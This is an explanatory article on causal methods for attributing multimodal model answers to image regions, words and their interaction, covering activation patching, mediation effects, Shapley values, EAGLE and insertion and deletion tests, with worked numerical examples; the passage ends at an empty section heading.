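# Causal Methods for Tracing Multimodal Model Decisions to Image and Text Features

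## How multimodal models combine images and text, and what it means for a feature to cause an answer

A multimodal model takes in more than one kind of input, here images and text, and produces one answer from them. Causal attribution means changing parts of the image or words in the text and running the model again to find out which of them the answer depended on. The answer alone doesn't show which inputs the model used. A model that answers "yellow" to a question about a banana's color may have used the pixels, or it may have produced the word that usually goes with bananas.

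When a model is shown a photograph of a banana recoloured blue and asked what colour it is, the image supports "blue" but the language prior supports "yellow". The language prior is the answer a model would favour from its training or the wording alone, whatever the image shows. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 493 images of objects in the wrong colour. Depending on the model, the colour in the picture outscored the object's usual colour on between 58% and 96% of the images. Where it lost, the output followed the language prior. A mistaken answer of "yellow" therefore has a fairly clear source, but a correct answer of "blue" could come from the skin of the fruit, a blue cast over the whole picture, or a hint in the question.

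### Three ways to join an image to a text

Nearly every current multimodal model first cuts the image into small squares called patches. A vision encoder, usually a transformer already trained on images, turns the patches into vectors (lists of numbers). Models differ in where they combine these vectors with the text.

In CLIP they meet at the very end. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained two separate networks on 400 million pairs of images and captions. One network turns an image into a single vector, the other turns a text into a single vector of the same length, and the output is a scaled cosine similarity:

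score(image, text) = e^t · cos(image vector, text vector)

The model learns the number t during training. Within each batch of N pairs, training raises the similarity of the N true pairings and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. CLIP doesn't generate text, so to ask it the banana question, one scores the photograph against "a blue banana" and "a yellow banana" and picks the caption with the higher score. The caption can't affect how the image network processes the picture, which makes tracing much simpler.

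*BLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) combines image and text at many points. Its text network is a stack of blocks, and each block has a cross-attention layer between the layer where words exchange information and the feed-forward network. This cross-attention layer lets every word position draw on the image vectors, which are kept separate from the text sequence. Llama 3.2 11B, one of the eleven open models that Vankadaru and DuTell compare in *Believing Is Seeing* (2026), also uses this approach.

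LLaVA, Qwen-VL and Gemma 3 put the image into the text sequence. LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), multiplies image features Z from a CLIP encoder by a trainable matrix W. The resulting vectors, H = WZ, have the same length as the vectors that represent words, so a language model can process them in the same way. Each is a visual token, meaning a vector that derives from one or more image patches and enters the language part of the model. LLaVA has 576 visual tokens per image, according to Basu, Grayson and colleagues in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024). *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes them as a prefix to the question. Qwen2.5-VL takes the same approach but uses a different encoder and images of varying resolution.

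Gemma 3 compresses images more heavily. Its encoder condenses an image of 896 by 896 pixels to 256 vectors, or visual tokens, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that patches of 14 by 14 pixels form a 64 by 64 grid, or 4,096 patches, which averaging reduces to a 16 by 16 grid. Each visual token therefore pools 16 patches, covering a square 56 pixels wide. A banana that fills a tenth of the photograph takes up about 26 tokens.

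Some models from 2026 drop the vision encoder. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 cuts the image into squares of 48 by 48 pixels and turns each into a visual token with a single matrix multiplication, though the other Gemma 4 sizes keep a vision transformer. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) groups it with Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, which passes 40-by-40 patches through a small four-layer network. This matters for attribution because, without an encoder, each visual token initially depends on only one square of pixels. A vision transformer lets the patches exchange information first, so a token from the corner of the image may already contain information about the banana in the middle.

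### Inside the language model

The visual tokens and the words then pass through the same language model, which is a stack of layers (34 in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3). At every position in the sequence, visual or textual, the model keeps a hidden state, a vector to which each layer adds something. Papers call this the "residual stream". *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the vector has 2,560 entries in that Gemma model.

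Attention heads and MLPs, which are small feed-forward networks, both add to the state at each position. An attention head brings in information from other positions and weights each one separately. An MLP transforms the state at one position independently of the others. After the last layer, the model uses the state at the final position to compute a score for every word in its vocabulary. The banana's blue color can therefore affect the answer only if attention heads carry that information from the visual positions to the final one.

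In an ordinary language model, a position cannot use information from later positions, so when the image comes before the question, the states at the visual tokens cannot depend on the question. Gemma 3 relaxes this rule among the image tokens, which attend to one another in both directions.

### What counts as a feature

An attribution is a score for how much a feature contributed to an output. Researchers use "feature" to mean three things, and the blue banana example includes all three.

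A feature can be a part of the input, such as an image patch, the region inside the banana's outline, or a word in the question. One tests such a feature by covering the region or deleting the word. Covering the banana removes its colour, shape, texture and size together, so this test cannot show which of them mattered.

A feature can also be a property of the scene, such as the colour blue. To test a property, experimenters change it while keeping the location in the image fixed. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) uses black-and-white line drawings and varies only how much of an object's outline is filled with colour, from 0% to 100% of its pixels, to find the point at which a model starts to report the object as having that colour.

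Finally, a feature can be a learned direction inside the model. A hidden state is a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, and there may be a direction along which shifting it makes "blue" more likely. Because the direction comes from training, it may not match what people mean by blue, and could just as well represent "odd colour for a fruit".

Mixing these up leads to errors, because one place can hold properties that favour different answers. *CounterCount* (2026) tested how models count the attributes of altered objects, where they tend to give the usual number. Replacing the object's name in the question with a generic word, such as "parrot" with "animal", barely changed accuracy or the bias. The image was evidently enough to trigger the usual answer. If colour works the same way, the banana's shape favours "yellow" while its skin favours "blue", and both properties are in the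 same patches. A single score for the region would show only the difference between these effects. Because an image can trigger the language prior, the prior is also not simply the text's share of the answer.

### An output that can be measured

An effect is a change in something, so the answer has to become a number. The model gives each word w in its vocabulary a raw score, its logit ℓ(w), and turns the logits into probabilities by p(w) = e^ℓ(w) / Σ e^ℓ(v), where the sum runs over all words v. The probability of "blue" is one candidate for the measure. Another is the logit difference, the raw score for one answer minus the raw score for a rival:

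ℓ(blue) − ℓ(yellow) = log [ p(blue) / p(yellow) ]

Every other word cancels out. Above zero, "blue" is ahead.

When measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most. They do so because a transformer's components add to the hidden state, and these additions affect the logits roughly linearly but the probabilities nonlinearly. Suppose "blue" and "yellow" are the only serious candidates. A component that adds 2 to the logit difference raises the probability of "blue" from 27% to 73% if the difference was −1 beforehand, but only from 98.2% to 99.8% if it was +4. Heimersheim and Nanda also describe a weakness of the logit difference. It rises when the logit for "yellow" falls as well as when the logit for "blue" rises, so an intervention that merely damages the model can look like evidence for "blue". Looking at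 the two logits separately helps distinguish these cases.

Vankadaru and DuTell call their version the margin, which is the logit of the answer the image supports minus the logit of the answer the prior supports. They measure the prior by computing the margin without an image, and they keep an item for a given model only if the prior's answer has the higher logit in that condition. Many answers have several tokens, and the margin uses only the first. To determine the model's actual decision, they sum the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each answer. For CLIP, which has no vocabulary to score, the difference between the scores of two captions serves the same purpose as the margin.

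### Total, direct and indirect effect

Let y be the logit difference between "blue" and "yellow". A feature's effect on y is always relative to a comparison input, the altered image or text against which one measures it (papers say baseline, corrupted input or counterfactual). Take the same photograph with the banana left yellow. The total effect of the colour is then

TE = y(blue banana) − y(yellow banana)

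In medicine, nobody can observe both outcomes for a single patient, who either took the drug or did not. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, point out that models avoid this problem because researchers can run both versions of the same input. They studied gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the language model GPT-2 gave "he" 0.14 times the probability of "she". Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1, a proportional change of about 92.6. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) states more generally that any deterministic feed-forward network is already a causal model, in which the input is the outside cause and the internal states are the variables it determines.

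The total effect covers every route from the pixels to the answer. To ask about one route, choose a mediator M, say the hidden states at the banana's visual tokens in some middle layer, and let the image and M come from different runs. (Copying a state from one run into another is activation patching.) With invented figures:

| Image given to the model | M taken from the run on | y |
|---|---|---|
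| yellow banana | yellow banana | −6 |
| blue banana | blue banana | +4 |
| blue banana | yellow banana | −4 |
| yellow banana | blue banana | 0 |

The total effect is 4 − (−6) = 10. For the direct effect, Vig and colleagues change the input but hold M at its old value, which gives −4 − (−6) = 2. This is the colour's influence through routes that avoid M. For the indirect effect, they keep the input fixed and change only M, which gives 0 − (−6) = 6.

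The direct effect of 2 and the indirect effect of 6 add up to 8 logits, 2 short of the total effect. Those 2 logits appear only when M and the rest of the network both carry values from the blue image. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) defines the indirect effect in the opposite direction, as the amount lost when the image stays blue and M returns to its yellow value, which here is 4 − (−4) = 8. Under this definition, the direct and indirect effects add up exactly to the total for any network, here 2 + 8 = 10. Under the definition of Vig and colleagues, this is guaranteed only for a linear model, though they found that the sum came close to the total in GPT-2, which surprised them.

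*The Hydra Effect* uses "direct effect" in a second sense. It intervenes on an internal component instead of the input, and defines the direct effect as the part of the component's effect on the logits that does not pass through later components.

### Sufficiency and necessity

In the table, putting the blue state into the yellow run raises y from −6 to 0, a tie, so the state is not quite sufficient for M to answer "blue". Removing the state from the blue run lowers y from 4 to −4, which changes the answer to "yellow", so the state is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric and that neither result implies the other.

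Adding features and deleting them can give different results, depending on whether the model combines the features through a logical AND or a logical OR. Suppose a model is shown a blue banana, asked what colour it is, and answers "blue". The blue skin and the word "colour" in the question form an AND, because each is necessary for the answer and neither is sufficient. If the question asks what fruit it is, the answer is "banana", and if the skin is yellow, the answer to the colour question is "yellow". An experimenter who starts from an input that lacks both features and adds only one of them will not get "blue". Now suppose the banana also has a sticker that reads "BLUE", and the model would rely on either the skin or the sticker. These two features form an OR, because either is sufficient when the question asks for the colour, and neither is necessary. An experimenter who only ever deletes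 one feature at a time will wrongly conclude that the skin and the sticker are both irrelevant.

In tests on real images, the object that contradicts the prior was partly necessary for the image's effect on the answer, and restoring it alone recovered a good part of that effect. When Vankadaru and DuTell blurred only that object, the margin fell by 0.59 to 1.91 logits. When they blurred the whole picture and restored only the object, the share of answers that followed the image rose by 10 to 35 percentage points on all nine models they tested.

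### Attention maps, probes and gradients

Researchers often use correlational evidence, which is easier to obtain than causal evidence. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu et al., 2025) distinguishes passive tools, which read a model's internal states, from causal tools, which change them. Passive tools can show that a state is correlated with the colour blue, or with the answer "blue", but not whether one caused the other.

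An attention map shows how much weight a head puts on each position. What the head moves is something else. In the formula of Basu and colleagues, the contribution of position j to position i in one layer is

a(i,j) = Σ over heads h of A_h(i,j) · x_j · V_h · O_h

Here A_h(i,j) is the attention weight, x_j is the hidden state at position j, and V_h and O_h are the head's value and output matrices. The map shows only A. A head can put 90% of its weight on the banana and still not favor "blue" over "yellow", if the vector x_j V_h O_h is close to zero or points in a direction that raises both answers equally. Later layers may also cancel the head's output. Lin and colleagues therefore warn against equating attention with explanation, though they grant that it helps people form hypotheses.

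A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as colour, from a model's hidden states. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues trained probes on all ten of their models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored above 0.86 a tenth of the way into every model and above 0.99 by the middle. Their confidence was almost the same whether the model went on to answer "blue" or "yellow". A separate measure, of how far the recoloured image shifted the hidden states, predicted the outcome of individual cases at 0.528, barely above chance. So a successful probe shows that the colour is present in the hidden states, but it is also present when the model fails. Across seven of the models, the gap between the two logits at the last layer did track success, with a correlation of 0.847. This correlation is partly expected, because a success is a case where that gap favours the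 image.

Gradients are a harder case, because a gradient does measure the effect of an intervention, but an infinitely small one. It gives the rate at which the output changes as a pixel changes slightly, whereas the question was about a full change from yellow to blue. Take the earlier figures, with y at +4 for the blue banana and −6 for the yellow, and use the probability of "blue" as the output. At +4 the slope is 0.018 per logit. Over the ten logits between the two bananas, that slope predicts a change of 18 percentage points, but the true change is 98. Measuring the logit difference instead removes this flattening, but not other kinds. With the sticker on the fruit, for example, the slope for the skin may be close to zero because the sticker is already enough to produce the answer.

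### Why "blue"?

A model's answer of "blue" can have more than one correct explanation, because each explanation compares the same run with a different alternative. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses 469 recoloured images, including a blue strawberry, with two questions: what colour the object is "here", and what colour it is "usually". It analyses only the images for which a model answers the first question with the pictured colour and the second with the normal colour. If the model meets this condition for the strawberry, the fruit's colour caused the answer "blue" to the "here" question, because a red strawberry would have led to "red". The wording also caused it, because asking about the "usual" colour would have led to "red" too.

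Comparing two inputs doesn't reveal the effects of what they have in common. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two prompts, one about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden, that each ask which country the person leads. The comparison finds the components that distinguish the two people but misses those that make the model answer with a country. Likewise, comparing a blue banana with a yellow one doesn't show why the model named a colour. To test that, one has to change the question to "What fruit is this?", and the result then depends on the output measure. The probability of "blue" falls sharply, but the logit difference between "blue" and "yellow" may hardly change, since the logits of both words fall together.

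| Feature changed | Comparison input | Output measure | What a large effect would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| colour of the banana | same photograph, yellow banana | logit difference, blue − yellow | the colour decided between the two answers |
| region of the banana | same photograph, region blurred | logit difference, blue − yellow | something in the region did, whether colour or shape |
| "here" in the question | "usually" | logit difference, blue − yellow | the wording turned the answer toward the picture |
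| "colour" in the question | "What fruit is this?" | probability of "blue" | the question called for a colour word |
| whole image | no image | logit difference, blue − yellow | the picture moved the output away from the prior |

All five effects can be large for one and the same photograph, and there is no reason why they should add up to anything.

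## Measuring what an image region or a word contributes

The simplest causal methods change only the model's input. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) sorts a large family of these methods by how they remove a feature, which output they measure, and how they turn the measurements into one number per feature. The last choice can determine whether a feature seems to matter.

### Two stop signs

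The obvious procedure is to delete one feature at a time, which papers call "leave-one-out":

contribution of i = f(all features) − f(all features except i)

This takes n + 1 runs of the model for n features. Suppose a photograph shows a road junction with two identical stop signs, and the question is "What must drivers do here?" Let f be the logit difference between "stop" and "yield", minus its value when both signs are hidden. Suppose f is 4 when either sign or both are visible. As with the banana's blue skin and its "BLUE" sticker, either sign is enough on its own. Covering one sign leaves the score at 4, so each sign's contribution is 0, even though covering both lowers the score to 0.

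*Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021), a finance paper about dividing an investment return among the decisions behind it, calls this failure under-allocation. Showing each sign alone has the opposite fault, because each sign gets f(sign) − f(nothing) = 4, for a total of 8 when there are only 4 to share.

Multimodal inputs often repeat evidence. Two patches of the same sign may each be enough for the model to answer, and the wording can duplicate the picture, as in "What must drivers do at the stop sign?" Deleting "stop" from that question may not change the answer while the sign is visible. Researchers could delete both patches and the word together as a single feature, but only if they already suspect that all three provide the same evidence.

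### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. In the version that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, apply to models, the players are features and v(S) is the score when only the features in the set S are present, with v(nothing) = 0. One adds the features in some order, notes how much each raises the score on arrival, and averages over all n! orders:

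φ(i) = (1/n!) · Σ over orders R of [ v(features before i in R, plus i) − v(features before i in R) ]

With two signs there are two orders.

| Order | Left sign adds | Right sign adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, then right | 4 − 0 = 4 | 4 − 4 = 0 | 4 |
| right, then left | 4 − 4 = 0 | 4 − 0 = 4 | 4 |
| average | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Each sign gets 2. The values add up to the full score. A feature that never changes the score, such as a cloud, gets 0, and two features that change it identically in every combination get equal values. If two scores are added together, each feature's value for the total is the sum of its values for the two scores. Only the Shapley value has all of these properties. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also prove that, outside degenerate cases, leave-one-out results are not Shapley values under any choice of players and payoff.

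A small Shapley value doesn't mean that a feature is weak. If the word "stop" in the question is also enough by itself, there are three interchangeable features with 4/3 each, and ten identical signs would get 0.4 each. Nor does the value show how the features work together. Imagine instead a single sign that the experimenter has cut into two halves, where the model needs both halves to read it:

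| | Deleting each alone | Showing each alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| either feature is enough | 0 and 0 | 4 and 4 | 2 and 2 |
| the model needs both | 4 and 4 | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 |

The two crude tests tell these cases apart and the Shapley value doesn't, so it is worth reporting all three.

An exact calculation needs the score of every subset, and 64 regions have about 18 billion billion subsets. Researchers usually average over a random sample of orders instead, though Ethayarajh and Jurafsky warn that the bounds on the error can be loose. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) hide many randomly chosen parts of the image at once and define a pixel's importance as the average score over the masks that leave it visible. If each region at the junction stays visible half the time, each sign gets 4, because the score is always 4 when that sign is visible. The sky gets 3, because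 three quarters of the masks show at least one sign. RISE therefore ranks both signs above the sky, whereas deleting one region at a time showed no effect, but its values can't be used to divide the score among the regions.

### EAGLE

*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combines showing and deleting image regions in a method called EAGLE. EAGLE adds regions to a set one at a time and applies both operations to the set as it grows. It needs only the model's output probabilities. Because it keeps the prompt fixed, it scores parts of the image but not words of the question.

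The user first picks the output tokens to explain, which may be one word or a whole sentence. An algorithm called SLICO then cuts the image into regions by grouping neighbouring pixels of similar colour. For any set S of regions, EAGLE computes a sufficiency score (the paper's "insight score") and a necessity score:

sufficiency(S) = Σ over chosen tokens of p(token | only S visible, prompt, earlier output tokens)

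necessity(S) = Σ over chosen tokens of [ 1 − p(token | everything except S visible, prompt, earlier output tokens) ]

F(S) = sufficiency(S) + necessity(S)

An example shows why it uses both. The probability of "stop" is 0.9 when at least one sign is visible and 0.1 otherwise, and the picture is divided into three regions: left sign, right sign and sky.

| S | Sufficiency | Necessity | F |
|---|---|---|---|
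| sky | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| left sign | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| left sign and sky | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| both signs | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

EAGLE searches greedily, adding whichever region raises F most at each step. Here it takes one sign, then the other, then the sky. With necessity alone, it could not choose the first region, because removing any single region leaves the probability at 0.9. With sufficiency alone, it could not choose the second, because one sign already brings the probability to 0.9 and adding the other sign or the sky does not raise it. Greedy search avoids trying every subset, but it still takes N(N + 1)/2 comparisons for N regions and is slow compared with methods that draw a map in one pass.

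The ranking then becomes a saliency map, a heat map of importance over the image. The top region gets 0. Each later region gets the previous region's value minus the absolute change in F that it caused itself, and a final step rescales the values. At the junction, the first sign gets 0 and the second gets −0.8. The sky also gets −0.8, because it did not change F. The second sign is therefore as pale as the sky even though the search correctly ranked it higher, so the ranking is a better guide than the colours when evidence is repeated.

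EAGLE also scores how far each token relied on visual evidence instead of the language prior. The natural test would compare the token's probability with the full image and with none. Chen and colleagues reject it because the probability may climb as the first regions appear and fall again as others follow, so that the two ends match although the image mattered in between. They follow the whole path instead. If p(r) is the token's probability with the top r regions visible, then

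I = Σ over r of [ p(r) − lowest value of p along the path ]

A flat path gives a score I of 0, which is meant to indicate reliance on the prior, while a large I is meant to indicate reliance on the image. However, the path starts with one region already visible, not with a blank image. In the junction example, that first region raises p to 0.9, where it stays, so I is 0 and the token is attributed to the prior even though it depends entirely on the signs. Such extreme cases are rare when an image is divided into dozens of regions, but the score still depends on when p rises. With 64 regions, a jump from 0.1 to 0.9 at the fifth region gives 60 × 0.8 = 48, and the same jump at the fortieth gives 25 × 0.8 = 20. The algorithm in the paper's supplement measures each point's distance below the highest value instead of above the lowest, which changes these scores to 3.2 and 31.2 and reverses their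 order. Both versions give a flat path 0, but the size of a nonzero score is hard to interpret.

### Insertion and deletion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests for comparing attribution methods without relying on whether a heat map looks right. The deletion test removes pixels from most to least important and plots the probability of the answer against the fraction removed. A good ranking makes the probability fall sharply early on, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from an image without usable detail and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

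If the three regions at the junction are equally large, the areas come out as follows.

| Ranking | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| left sign, right sign, sky | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| left sign, sky, right sign | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| sky, left sign, right sign | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Deletion penalises a ranking that overlooks the second sign, but insertion doesn't. Both scores also depend on what replaces the missing pixels. For insertion, Petsiuk and colleagues restore pixels onto a blurred copy of the image, because an oval patch on a plain background might look like a balloon to the classifier. For deletion, they set pixels to a constant value, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings.

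Chen and colleagues compared EAGLE with three other methods. LLaVA-CAM weights the model's internal activation maps by gradients. iGOS++ uses gradients to learn a mask that keeps the answer's score high when its region is shown and low when it is hidden. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) adapted iGOS++ to multimodal models in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* TAM, from *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (2025), measures how strongly each visual token's state points to a given word. In the table, EAGLE's result is before the slash and the best result among the other methods is after it. The insertion and deletion columns cover whole captions of COCO photographs and exclude TAM because it handles one token at a time.

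| Model | Insertion | Deletion | Pointing game | Wrong answers corrected by removing at most 10% of regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.597 / 0.530 | 0.455 / 0.517 | 80.5% / 66.2% | 77.5% / 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0.648 / 0.533 | 0.435 / 0.489 | 81.0% / 58.2% | 80.4% / 42.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.701 / 0.561 | 0.460 / 0.507 | 77.9% / 67.3% | 73.9% / 35.4% |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 0.767 / 0.627 | 0.465 / 0.573 | 80.5% / 57.8% | 80.0% / 38.8% |

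EAGLE also led on MMVP, a set of questions about images, but by a smaller margin. On LLaVA-1.5, its insertion score was 0.796 against 0.776. Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller margin to the answers relying more on reasoning and the language prior than captions do.

EAGLE's lead on insertion and deletion is partly built in, because it searches for a ranking whose top regions are sufficient and necessary, which is nearly what the two curves measure. The pointing game is a more independent test. It counts how often the highest point of the map for a word, such as "boat", falls inside the box that people drew around the object. TAM's maps met this test for 18% of words on LLaVA-1.5 and 54% on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, so its results depend heavily on the model. But the pointing game rewards agreement with people. As Petsiuk and colleagues note, a classifier may recognise a car by the road under it,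 and a map that correctly showed this would count as a miss.

The last column comes from a test on hallucinations, here wrong answers about whether an object is in the picture. The questions come from a benchmark called RePOPE and take the form "Is there a truck in the image?" For each mistake, EAGLE attributed the correct answer, and the experimenters then removed the regions that counted against it until the model answered correctly. On LLaVA-1.5 this required removing 8.4% of the regions on average, compared with 47.7% for iGOS++. The result is strong evidence that a few regions can cause such a mistake, since removing them corrects it. The method can't be used to detect mistakes, because the search requires knowing the right answer beforehand. Covering the regions can also affect how the model describes the image. Qwen2.5-VL 7B first answered that a picture contained no truck, and after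 the intervention it reported one, partly hidden by "a large black shape that appears to be edited into the photo".

Greedy search can also fail when no single region affects the answer on its own. If the segmentation cut each of the two stop signs from the earlier example in half, and the model could read a sign only when both halves were visible, then one half alone would be useless, and removing one half would leave the other sign intact. All four halves would have the same F as the sky, 0.2, so EAGLE would have no basis for choosing its first region. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by sampling whole sets of regions of a fixed size, keeping the best, and sampling the regions in those sets more often in the next round. A single mask found this way corrected 255 of 270 wrong RePOPE answers by Qwen2.5-VL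 3B and 288 of 300 by LLaVA-1.5. It helped much less as a starting point for a full greedy ranking. On the Qwen model, insertion rose from 0.9305 to 0.9353 on POPE, a related benchmark, and fell from 0.8055 to 0.8045 on RePOPE. Greedy search therefore seems to miss little when the goal is a complete ranking, and the sampling is useful mainly for finding a single compact set.

### When the answer is a sentence

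The tests so far work best on a one-word answer. In a longer one, the model predicts each token from the image, the question and the tokens it has already written. If one covers a region and lets the model write afresh, it may produce a different sentence, and there is then no matching token to compare. Researchers therefore feed the original answer back in and ask how probable each of its tokens still is, a procedure called teacher forcing. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) defines the effect of a region on token t as

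Δ(t) = log p(token t | full input, earlier tokens) − log p(token t | input without the region, same earlier tokens)

These effects add up over a passage to the log of the ratio between its two probabilities.

The earlier tokens act as a mediator, and fixing them leaves only the direct effect on the token being scored. Suppose the model writes, "The sign is red and has eight sides, so drivers must stop." Covering the sign makes "red" and "eight" less probable but may hardly affect "stop", because the words before it already make it predictable. A score for "stop" alone would therefore make the sign seem irrelevant. A score for the whole sentence includes the effect on "red" and "eight", but it also counts tokens that depend only on grammar.

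Xing and colleagues found the same pattern inside a name. When asked who made a painting, LLaVA-1.5 named Leonardo da Vinci, but after they blurred the picture completely, it named Vincent van Gogh. Yet with the original answer held fixed, blurring barely changed the probabilities of the tokens "ardo", "da", "V" and "inci", which follow almost automatically once the name has begun. They therefore keep only tokens whose log-probability drops by more than a set threshold when the image is blurred, and they exclude the first token of the answer. Chen and colleagues report results for a similar selection of tokens alongside those for whole captions. On Qwen2.5-VL 7B, EAGLE's deletion score falls from 0.460 for all tokens to 0.299 for the sensitive ones, which shows how much the other tokens dilute the measurement.

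Text can take over from the image as the model's source of visual information. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-VL 32B count objects of a given colour, reasoning step by step, and blocked attention from the answer to the visual tokens starting at different points. Accuracy fell most when they blocked it from the start. The loss was about two thirds as large when blocking began after 32 tokens, and small when it began after 64. Blocking didn't reduce accuracy when the prompt listed every object's colour, but a similar list without the colours didn't prevent the loss. The model also stores visual information outside the written text. Even with the same opening words, the accuracy lost to later blocking depended on whether the question's tokens had been able to draw on the image.

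Measuring what an image contributes to a word through earlier words requires tracing its influence back through them. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) does this for text-only models. The method gives each generated token non-negative weights over all the tokens before it, with the weights summing to 1. It then multiplies the weights along each path and adds the products. In the stop sign example, with invented weights, "red" might have a weight of 0.8 on the sign and 0.2 on the question, while "stop" has 0.7 on "red", 0.2 on the question and 0.1 on the sign. The sign's total share in "stop" is then 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.66.

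*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to images. In one example, the decisive evidence is an officer's cap, and the influence of its patch reaches the answer through generated words such as "wearing" and "badge". Direct attribution ranks that patch 164th of 176. Following the single strongest path raises it to 51st, and adding up all paths raises it to 2nd. Across six benchmarks on Qwen3-VL 8B, leaving out the indirect paths lowered the insertion score for image patches from 0.631 to 0.578 and raised the deletion score from 0.327 to 0.362. The weights come from attention and the vectors it moves, not from interventions, so the causal support for the rankings comes from the deletion and insertion tests.

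Other researchers treat the influence of earlier words as contamination and subtract it. In *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, the raw map for "fork" also highlights the region that supported the earlier word "plate". *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (2026) gives the example of a caption that mentions a horse and then its rider, where the map for "rider" spills onto the horse. Token Activation Map (TAM) subtracts a blend of the earlier words' maps, weighted by textual similarity. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, also subtract a blend, but they give most weight to the positions whose predictions least resemble the current one, because they expect those maps to be less likely to contain evidence for the target word. Together with averaging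 over several versions of the image, this raised a measure of overlap with the named objects from 39.10 to 44.45 on COCO captions with Qwen2-VL 2B. Subtraction helps show where the model located the rider, but it can hide part of why the caption mentions a rider at all, since the horse may have contributed.

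## Dividing an answer between image, text and their interaction

Scores for single patches and words do not show how much an answer depended on the image as a whole. That amount is hard to define because part of an answer may come from the combination of image and text rather than from either alone. The several ways of handling this part give different shares for the image and the text.

Suppose a model receives a chest X-ray and a short clinical note and answers "pneumonia". The output measure is the log-odds of that answer, log [p / (1 − p)], which is 0 when the probability is 50%. The comparison inputs are a different X-ray and a different note. With invented figures:

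| X-ray | Note | Log-odds of "pneumonia" |
|---|---|---|
| replaced | replaced | −1 |
| original | replaced | 1 |
| replaced | original | 0 |
| original | original | 5 |

The total effect is 5 − (−1) = 6. Restoring the X-ray alone adds 2 and restoring the note alone adds 1. If the two worked independently, restoring both would add 3, but it adds 6. The remainder is the interaction:

interaction = v(both) − v(image only) − v(text only) + v(neither) = 5 − 1 − 0 + (−1) = 3

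| Division | Image | Text | Interaction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| restore each input alone, keep the interaction apart | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Shapley values | 3.5 | 2.5 | none | 6 |
| remove each input from the full pair | 5 | 4 | none | 9 |

The top row gives the effect of each input without the other, and the effect that requires both. The bottom row is more useful for judging whether the diagnosis would hold with a faulty X-ray, and it shows a drop of 5 points when the X-ray is replaced. The two figures in that row add up to 9, which is more than the total effect, because each includes the whole interaction. The Shapley value gives half of the interaction to each input, so it lies midway between the other two rows. It is the natural choice if the two shares must add up to the total, but the equal split is a convention and not a property of the model. By this measure, 58% of the answer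 came from the X-ray, although the X-ray alone accounts for only a third of the total effect.

An interaction can also be negative. If the log-odds were 5 with the X-ray alone, the note alone or both together, as with the two stop signs, the separate effects would each be 6 and the interaction −6. *MultiSHAP* (2025) computes the same difference for each pair of an image patch and a word, averaged over many combinations of the other features. It treats a negative value as a sign of conflict or redundancy, but we can't tell which from the value alone.

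The size of the interaction depends on the output measure. In the X-ray case, the four log-odds correspond to probabilities of 27%, 73%, 50% and 99%. In probability, the separate effects are 46 and 23 percentage points, and the interaction is 3. The interaction therefore makes up half of the total effect in log-odds but about 4% in probability. The share is smaller in probability because the separate effects alone would raise it to 96%, and it cannot exceed 100%.

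An interaction between image and text does not show where in the model the two are combined. CLIP processes the image and caption in separate networks and combines them only in the final score, which is a product of the networks' output vectors. If u and w are the vectors for the image and the caption, and u₀ and w₀ are those for the comparison inputs, the interaction is (u − u₀) · (w − w₀), up to a constant factor, and can be large. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* that ordinary heat maps for such models omit these interactions.

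### Earlier measures of modality shares

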